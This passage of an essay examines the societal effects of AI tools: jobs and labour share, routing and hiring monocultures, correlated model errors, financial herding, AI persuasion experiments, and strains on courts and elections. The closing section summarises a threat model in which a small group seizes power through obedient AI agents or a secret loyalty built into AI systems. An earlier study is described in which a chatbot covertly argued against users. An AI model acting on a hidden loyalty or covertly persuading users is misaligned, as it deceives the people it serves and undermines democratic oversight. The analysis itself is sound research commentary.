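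IBTimes UK also reports Goldman Sachs's finding that employment in American call centres is 39% below its earlier trend. That is a much bigger fall than in any of the broad averages, which can stay steady even when a single occupation collapses.

An Anthropic study described in IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) found no clear rise in unemployment among US workers in jobs exposed to AI by early 2026. But since ChatGPT's release, the chance of people aged 22 to 25 finding a job in an exposed occupation had fallen by about 14% relative to jobs that AI hardly touches. The study also estimated that AI could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people were using it for only 33%. Most of the effect may therefore be still to come, though it may come slowly, as those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect.

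In The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), Brynjolfsson worries about an economy that keeps its total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". Losing entry-level jobs could also make tool AI less safe. A tool AI is only as safe as the person who checks its plans, and today's experts learned to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that firms are now handing to AI. Each firm has little reason to keep training beginners who may leave for a competitor.

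### Labour's share, productivity and profits

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). A separate official series, which measures the share differently, fell to 52.9% in the second quarter, its lowest since it began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

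Restrepo's model predicts a change in this direction, but the decline began around 1970, and economists usually blame weaker unions and factories moving abroad. AI can also lower labour's share of national income without replacing anyone. If wages make up half of national income and technology companies' profits add 2% to the total, labour's share falls from 50% to 49% even though every worker earns as much as before.

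Productivity figures show little sign that AI has transformed the economy. Output per hour rose by 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). By the third quarter it was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the previous two years. This fits the weak-links argument, but it also fits the possibility that firms are still learning to use AI. Productivity often changes for other reasons, such as a boom in construction or a change in who is working. Hourly pay fell by 0.1% after inflation in the year to the second quarter.

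Companies' own reports are just as undramatic. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than the year before. The survey relies on managers' judgement, and "any effect" could be very small. Effects on profit are also a poor guide to effects on jobs. In the translation example, competition forced the agency to pass the entire saving on to customers, so it could cut four-fifths of its staff and report no extra profit.

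### Tools that make workers more valuable

Some economists think society can choose a better kind of tool. In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". Such an AI might help people do their current jobs better, learn new skills, or take on tasks they couldn't attempt before. Nature's *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026) also calls for tools that amplify people's expertise instead of a race to replace workers.

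In their longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets will produce too little pro-worker AI. An employer saves on wages when it cuts jobs but doesn't bear all the losses of the workers it lets go, and developers design products for employers. The paper also blames an ideology that treats automation as the natural goal of AI. Its nine proposals include changes to the tax code, stronger antitrust enforcement, and legal protection for the expertise that workers supply to AI systems.

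In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans, who also wants technology to make incomes more equal, says he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was after reading the paper. The translation example suggests he has a point. A tool that lets one translator do the work of five makes translators more valuable if demand for translation is elastic and most of them redundant if it isn't, and the developer can't tell from the design which will happen. In the Ide and Talamàs model, AI advice raises the pay of the least knowledgeable partly by making human experts less scarce, so the same tool can be good for one group of workers and bad for another.

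AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that technology's effects on jobs result from millions of business decisions, which no plan made in Washington can steer. That is a good argument against having officials approve individual products, but a weaker one against changing the tax code, because governments already influence whether a firm hires a person or buys software by taxing wages and machinery differently.

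The payroll data modestly support the pro-worker side, since employment has held up where people use AI to help with their own work. But how people use AI may depend more on the job than on the design of the tool. For example, a chatbot can write most of an advertisement for a copywriter but can't take over a patient's care from a nurse.

Public policy may have more influence over demand. Acemoglu and colleagues want targeted investment in health care and education, where many people would like more attention than they now get. If a tool let each nurse or tutor help twice as many people, there would be no shortage of patients and pupils. In many countries, though, the government pays for most of this care and teaching. Whether the extra demand turned into jobs would depend on whether the finance ministry bought more of both or kept the savings.

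## What goes wrong when everyone follows the same adviser?

Advice can be right for each person who asks and still leave them all worse off, because the best choice for one person often depends on what the others do. Traffic is the simplest example.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a town to a city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route takes a narrow road to village A, then a motorway to the city. The southern route takes a motorway to village B, then a narrow road to the city. Each motorway always takes 45 minutes, while the time in minutes on each narrow road is the number of cars using it divided by 100. Drivers split evenly, because if one route were quicker, some would switch to it. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 65 minutes.

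Now the council opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross, so drivers can use both narrow roads and skip both motorways. The first driver to try it gets to the city in about 40 minutes, so a navigation app would be right to recommend it. But the shortcut stays quicker than the alternatives however many people take it, so all 4,000 eventually do. Each narrow road then takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. Going back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone's trip is 15 minutes longer than before the link opened, although the app gave every driver the quickest route available. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968.

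| Drivers using the shortcut | Their time (minutes) | Time on the old routes | Average for all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

A developer who tried the app on 500 drivers would find that it saved each of them 20 minutes, and the town's average travel time would also fall slightly. The town as a whole is worse off only when more than 1,000 drivers follow the advice. The app could stop recommending the shortcut after the first 500, but the other 3,500 drivers would then have a good reason to switch to a rival app that showed it.

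Braess's paradox is harder to confirm on real roads. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of causing it, especially in Los Angeles, but these accusations don't establish that the apps are responsible. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway, as the paradox would predict. When delays grow in proportion to traffic, a new road can raise total travel time by at most a third.

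### When a better adviser makes a group worse off

In the traffic example, drivers get in one another's way. A shared adviser can also do harm by removing second opinions. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant one variety of crop. The usual worry is that a single disease could destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

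In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rely on its own manager's ranking or on software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a simplified version, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each of the two managers ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The software ranks that candidate first 80% of the time and far down the list otherwise. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

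| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the software | 56% | 40% |

A firm is more likely to hire the outstanding candidate if it uses the software, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and each has a 40% chance. Each would have had a 42% chance if both had kept their managers. A second manager often notices someone the first has missed, while a mistake at the top of a shared list makes both firms miss the best candidate. The pair does best when only one firm uses the software, hiring the outstanding candidate 92% of the time, but neither firm wants to be the one without it.

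The harm occurs only over a certain range of accuracy. In this example, both firms adopt the software once it is right more than 75% of the time, and they are better off for it once it passes 84%. A much better adviser can therefore be worth the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a broader class of such hiring models, firms acting selfishly still achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon.) The proof assumes that each adviser is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If advice is systematically biased, the loss can be much larger.

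Job applicants face a different problem, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job. In a second simulation, shared models had an advantage for applicants, because those who got offers tended to get several and could take the job they liked best. Firms did best when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike.

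### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Using models from rival companies may not be enough to avoid a monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

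Later tests of newer models also found a great deal of overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent advisers. If *n* advisers have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

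*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

advisers whose errors are unrelated. For these three models, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Someone who consults all three and finds that they agree has much less confirmation than it seems.

Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because models can share a tendency to pick particular answer letters regardless of the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced one pattern of errors across 24 models to this tendency, though a single small model was mostly responsible. But models also share errors when there are no letters to choose from. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. By the same formula, 30 such estimates provide less information than two independent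 ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher error correlation, 0.77, among three older models' forecasts of real events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 should be discounted because any two forecasters will miss in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found no sign that the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, after ChatGPT came out. But the test would probably have missed a small effect, and skilled forecasters may be less inclined than most people to rely on a chatbot.

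All of these studies count shared mistakes. Shared correct answers can do harm too, as they did on the road to the city.

### Similar trades and faster runs

Financial markets have both problems, because traders can worsen prices for one another and many of them may use the same few models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar investments and to sell them at the same time in a crisis. Firms that have borrowed to invest are the most exposed.

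Suppose a fund owns £100 million of shares, bought with £90 million of loans and £10 million of its own money. Its lenders don't let it hold shares worth more than ten times its own money. If prices fall by 2%, the shares are worth £98 million and the fund's own money shrinks to £8 million. It may now hold only £80 million of shares, so it must sell £18 million. Suppose also that every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. If one fund followed this strategy, its sales would lower the price by only a further 0.18%. If ten such funds had taken the same advice, they would sell £180 million between them and lower the price by 1.8%, almost as much as the original fall, and they would all have to sell again.

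A manager would be right to approve every one of these trades, because refusing would break the terms of the loan. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't protect the market from the combined effect of ten sensible trades, though it does protect each fund from making a foolish one.

The harm from a shared flaw could also build up unnoticed for years. The Bank of England describes a case in which many lenders rely on the same model components or data, underestimate the same risk and so lend too much. It compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms collectively mispriced risk and helped fuel a debt bubble.

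In a run, investors or depositors rush to take their money out before others do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model this as a choice in which each person does best to stay if most others will stay, and to leave first if most will leave. In this model, better information makes runs more sudden but not more likely. Suppose investors leave a bank when they judge its health to be below 50 out of 100. If their judgements can be off by up to 20 points, the first withdrawals come when the bank's health is at about 70, which gives its managers and regulators some warning. If they all use the same tool and can judge the bank's health to within a point, almost nobody leaves until it falls to 51, and everyone has left by 49.

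Shared information also makes it easier for investors to act together, whether they stay or run, but speed makes runs more likely. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of teaching slides, argues that central banks respond at human speed, and a bank that expects no help in time has more reason to run. Banks that react slowly can also lose more money. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank got out early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. That forecast mostly concerns AI that trades by itself. An AI used strictly as a tool would act more slowly, because a person has to read its advice and place the order.

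Regulators might not foresee the danger. Danielsson expects most of them to use the same few models as the banks they supervise, so they would miss whatever the banks miss. They might even find the banks' matching reports reassuring. He also points out that models learn least about extreme events, which are rare in the data, and that people will have learned to trust the models during calm periods.

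So far, there is little sign of this in practice. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Bank is running simulations to see whether AI agents would herd during a sell-off. The best evidence comes from older technology. Computerised trading strategies contributed to the crash of October 1987, and in August 2007 funds that used similar mathematical strategies all sold at once. Those episodes show that shared strategies can be dangerous, but we can't use them to estimate how much more similar AI would make firms' strategies.

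Banks could also lose money on AI because they have lent to the companies building it. This risk is separate from traders herding on the same AI advice, since either could occur without the other. Danielsson thinks the investment boom threatens the whole financial system mainly if banks hold AI debt that regulators can't easily see.

### Would variety or trading halts prevent it?

People who use the same model may get more varied advice if they ask it different questions, but rewording alone seems to help very little. Hossain and colleagues used two styles of prompt with their smaller models and found that errors were just as correlated across styles as within them. Private data should help more. A pension fund with payments due in 30 years and a hedge fund with loans due tomorrow ought to get different advice from the same model, though the studies above can't measure this because they gave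 every model identical questions. The Bank of England also notes that investment managers could use AI to offer more customised products, which would make their clients' holdings less alike. This protection is probably weaker in a crash, when everyone is looking at the same falling price.

Competition among AI companies may not provide much variety. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. Adding five weaker open-weight models to the six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own, so a bank would have to accept slightly worse advice to get more variety.

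*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 between older versions of Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions. So whether two models provide a real second opinion seems to depend on the subject as well as the models, and a buyer can't tell from the brand names.

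Markets do reward people who disagree. In the example of the ten funds, an eleventh with no debt could buy the shares cheaply and stop the fall, and an AI tool might well advise it to. Danielsson accepts that AI would calm markets if it advised firms to stay in them. But he worries that firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care only about survival on the remaining day, when a firm that might be bankrupt by the evening has no reason to buy shares, even at a low price.

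Exchanges can also use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a steep fall. These suit a tool AI fairly well, since a pause gives people time to question its advice. But a halt on a stock exchange doesn't stop depositors from emptying a bank, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Danielsson and Uthemann also discuss central-bank facilities that would lend automatically once a crisis began. If banks knew help would arrive within minutes, they would have less reason to run, though they might take more risks beforehand.

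## Can courts, elections and public debate cope with such tools?

Unlike a stock exchange, which can halt trading when too many orders arrive, a court can't stop accepting lawsuits, and an election has to take place on the appointed day. A tool AI could strain such institutions by removing most of the effort of writing, which many of them rely on as a filter, and by arguing more persuasively than people do. Easier writing has already changed at least one large job market, but AI persuasion is so far much easier to find in experiments than in elections.

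### Why it helps that writing is hard

Even a dull cover letter is useful to an employer, because the applicant took the trouble to write it. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal works when the people an employer wants can send it more easily than everyone else can.

Suppose a well-suited applicant needs one hour to write a letter tailored to a job, and a poorly suited one needs three because they don't understand the work. If applicants will spend up to two hours on a letter to improve their chances, only the well-suited ones will write tailored letters, so an employer can identify them by their letters. If a tool cuts both times to a minute, everyone sends a tailored letter. The letters are better written than before, but the employer can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

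Public bodies have a similar filter, often an unplanned one. A lawsuit, a grant application or a detailed objection to a new road takes days of work or a lawyer's fee, so most people don't bother unless they care about the result. This filter has never been fair, because it also stops people with a good case but little money or education. A tool that removes it will let in good claims as well as bad ones.

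### What happened to job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through that period, and in April 2023 the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals.

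They had a language model score the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details of the job. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job advert and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only a minute and a half, but the same person wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to do the job well if hired.

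| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Words per proposal | 89 | 111 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a clearly better proposal | $26 | $15 |

The last row compares proposals one standard deviation apart, and its second figure covers March to July 2024. By then a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the freelancer would do good work. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the link between effort and tailoring had reversed, so freelancers who spent the least time tended to send the most tailored text.

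Applications per job more than doubled, but employers considered only about five more of them. Freelancers therefore had to send more than twice as many applications to win the same amount of work, which gives them all another reason to use the tool. Some of the increase in applications may have other causes, since the share from people who had never won a job on the site also rose.

AI also changed coding work itself, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of losing the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the most able fifth 19% less often and from the least able fifth 14% more often. The rest of a freelancer's profile gave almost no clue to their ability, so employers chose mainly on price, which put able freelancers at a disadvantage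 because they tended to need higher pay.

The total loss was small, at about 1% of the value that employers and freelancers together got from the market. Employers came out slightly ahead, because lower wages more than made up for worse work. The simulation also assumes that proposals become worthless, whereas real employers still gave them some weight in 2024. So the market became less fair but kept working. This is less reassuring about courts, because a lower price can't make up for a wrong verdict the way lower wages made up for worse work.

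### Too much to read

Sheer volume can also overwhelm an institution. In an invented example, a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 950. If AI makes suing easier and the number of cases rises by 5%, the court still keeps up. If it rises by 20%, the court receives 1,140 cases and falls another 140 behind every year. After five years, 700 cases are waiting, and a new claimant waits more than eight months for the court to reach their case. Any institution working close to its limit can start falling steadily behind after a fairly small increase in demand.

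Research funders have already had to respond to a surge of this kind. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one scientist. It introduced the limit after AI tools enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 in a single round. The limit reduces the number of applications. It also restores some of an application's value as a sign that the scientist believes in the idea, because scientists now have to choose which six to submit.

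Courts can't easily ration lawsuits in the same way. Their best-known problem with AI so far has been invented precedents. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine over a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A clerk can quickly catch an invented case by looking it up in the law reports, but a judge needs much longer to reject a weak argument that looks plausible.

Regulators who ask for public comments have often treated a large number of letters as a rough sign that many people care. Once one person can use AI to produce 1,000 different letters in an afternoon, the number of letters is very weak evidence of that, even if every argument in them is sound.

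### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

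The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
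| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap a little, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds.

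False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners had made more false claims. This is perhaps the most worrying result for public debate, because someone who doesn't care about accuracy has little to lose by making false claims.

The speed test also gives a clue about strict tools, which can only draft replies for a person to send. A campaign volunteer who pasted in each draft would be slower than an AI chatting directly, but could still send 300 words at a time. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it's unclear how much of its lead the AI would keep if only its speed were limited.

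In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. So the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

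### Why the effect is hard to find outside experiments

People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, but a company that wanted to influence the public could slant its chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried this on some of the 3,160 people in an eight-week experiment. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation with an AI.

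Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. One possible reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unprompted.

A shift of 1 point might still matter if one company's chatbot reached most of a country and pushed everyone the same way, since some elections are decided by smaller margins. But changing someone's mind about one policy doesn't necessarily change their vote. The company would also risk a scandal if anyone found out.

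Open persuasion is much stronger, but most people won't engage with it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot. Only 1.7% of them replied. At that rate, a campaign that contacts 100,000 voters will get 1,700 replies. If the AI changes the minds of 21% of those who reply, as the open conversation did, it will persuade 357 people, or about 0.4% of those contacted. If the effect fades as quickly as Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about 50 will still be persuaded some months later. Even that estimate is probably too high, because some people may reply with only a rude word instead of having a conversation.

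AI could still make campaigning cheaper. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, against $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce. Campaigns using AI would save a quarter to a half, but their rivals could do the same.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

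American campaigns spent at least $187 million in 2026 to show adverts made with AI, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies they spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because earlier spending was so low.

The $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the project looks for news reports about AI adverts, for disclaimers, and for signs of AI in the adverts it already monitors. This method will miss a realistic advert that nobody has labelled or reported, and the project describes its totals as undercounts. The money was spent on showing the adverts, and campaigns would probably have spent much of it on conventional ones otherwise.

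More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the adverts had made little difference, partly because many were absurd. One showed Democratic politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated support for Democrats by about four points in key races, though they should have overestimated it if the Republican adverts had worked.

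This evidence is weak. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. An experiment that showed an AI-made advert to one group of voters and a conventional one to a similar group would be better evidence than strategists' opinions. The midterms make an enormous effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

They also provide little evidence about conversations with AI, which differ from adverts containing AI-generated pictures. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But these participants had also agreed to take part.

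Foreign propaganda has also had little success. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. But OpenAI can report only on the operations it catches, and the most effective ones may be the hardest to catch.

Fake adverts may do more damage by making voters suspicious than by persuading them. An election has to produce a result that the losers accept. According to NHPR, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading AI-made video or audio had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. If a candidate loses narrowly in a country where most people have this worry, supporters already have a reason to reject the result, even if no fake changed anyone's vote.

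### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that AI threatens the rule of law, universities and a free press, which they consider a much deeper danger than spam and propaganda. They see these institutions as ways for people to cooperate and adapt to change. An institution can adapt only if its members take responsibility for decisions, explain them to one another, and feel able to challenge the usual way of doing things. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens all of this by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short, and isolating people from each other.

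Judges sometimes change their minds while writing an opinion because they find that their reasons don't hold up. If a tool writes a fluent justification for whatever the judge first thought, the judge may never notice the problem. The opinion might read better than one the judge wrote alone, and neither side in the case could tell from the text that the judge hadn't tested the reasons by writing them out.

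The argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) doesn't depend on anyone misusing the technology. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the paper holds that the design of AI systems is itself incompatible with democratic institutions. It also predicts that without rules to limit AI, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

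The paper makes a good case that AI can damage an institution while seeming to improve its work, but its prediction is much harder to defend. Institutions vary in how much they depend on the process of deciding. A passport office mostly needs to get its answers right, whereas a jury trial is supposed to involve ordinary people arguing with one another. The prediction will also be difficult to test. As a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out, polls have shown trust in institutions falling year after year, so a further fall wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

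### Can institutions use the same tools?

The best reply to these worries is that courts, newspapers and government offices can use AI too. This is partly why Aguirre hopes that people can manage tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that AI has so far made public discussion worse, but that people could use it to trace a claim to the original data, or to help large groups agree on a plan that no member would risk starting alone.

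AI can read in bulk. Galdin and Silbert used it to score about 1.6 million job proposals, and in a small check its scores agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores agreed with each other. A court that used such a tool to summarise filings and check citations might work 15% faster. The court in the earlier example could then decide 1,150 cases a year, just enough to keep up with the 1,140 new cases it receives.

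But better reading can't recover information that is no longer in the text. The same method could score proposals from before and after ChatGPT, though after ChatGPT a high score no longer predicted good work. An institution in that position needs evidence that is still hard to fake, such as an interview, a supervised test or a record of past work.

These replacements have drawbacks. Interviews take staff time, which the institution was already short of. Relying on past work shuts out newcomers. A refundable deposit would discourage frivolous lawsuits, but would also deter people who can't spare the money. A regulator that required commenters to prove their identity would stop one person from posing as 1,000, but might also silence employees who want to criticise their own company.

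Defences against persuasion are at an early stage. By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI-made media in political advertising, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There was still no federal law. Disclaimers may help people tell whether a video is real, but research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite didn't find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive.

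Teaching people what to expect from AI may work slightly better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people, in which short warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 2 points, from about 8. People also have some resistance of their own. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when its purpose was to persuade them.

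A voter could also ask a second AI to check the first one's claims. Nobody can check 37 claims by hand during a 14-minute conversation, but a tool could do it in seconds. This would work best for people who already suspect they are being misled. The check would be less reliable than it seems if both models made the same mistakes, as models from rival companies often do.

If Hartzog and Silbey are right, using AI to cope with AI could do some of the harm they fear. A tenant fighting an eviction may want to be heard as well as to win, and a judge who has read only a summary can't honestly say the court listened. Institutions could limit this harm by using AI for chores such as checking citations and leaving the arguments to people. A court that did so would save less time, and if lawsuits kept increasing, it would eventually need more judges.

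## Who gains power when only a few hold the tool?

Courts and elections come under strain when almost everyone can use a capable tool. The danger is different if only a few people have the best one, since they may no longer need other people's help or fear their resistance. A president might need fewer officials, and a country might come to believe it could disarm a nuclear rival.

### Why rulers need other people

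States depend on their citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments roughly in line with what people want. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, any of whom can refuse an order.

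Oil-rich countries show what can happen when this dependence weakens. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" when its government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of its people's taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens tend to have less say. This isn't inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

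A tool AI could replace only some of the people a ruler needs. It can't arrest anyone, but it can draft decrees, analyse intelligence and plan a campaign, which used to take lawyers, analysts and staff officers. It therefore weakens the check these experts provide when they refuse to help or tell a newspaper what they have seen.

Suppose a ruler's illegal plan to stay in office needs 50 people who know its purpose, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plan's chance of staying secret is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. If a tool does the work of 40 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. The ruler could also use the tool to search personnel records for the ten people least likely to object. If each of them had a 1% chance of exposing the plan, its chance of staying secret would be about 90%.

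These figures are invented, and real people influence one another. One public resignation, for example, can encourage others. The ruler must also give orders to thousands of police officers and soldiers once the plan begins, and a tool that can help keep the conspiracy secret until then can't make them obey.

### Which kinds of coup need agents?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a head of state, could use advanced AI to seize power. One way is to replace officials and soldiers with an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Another is to build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or government later adopts. Both rely mainly on AI agents. If these agents fly the drones and run the ministries, there may be nobody left to refuse orders. An AI used only as a tool could slant its advice if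 it had a secret loyalty, but people would still have to act on that advice.

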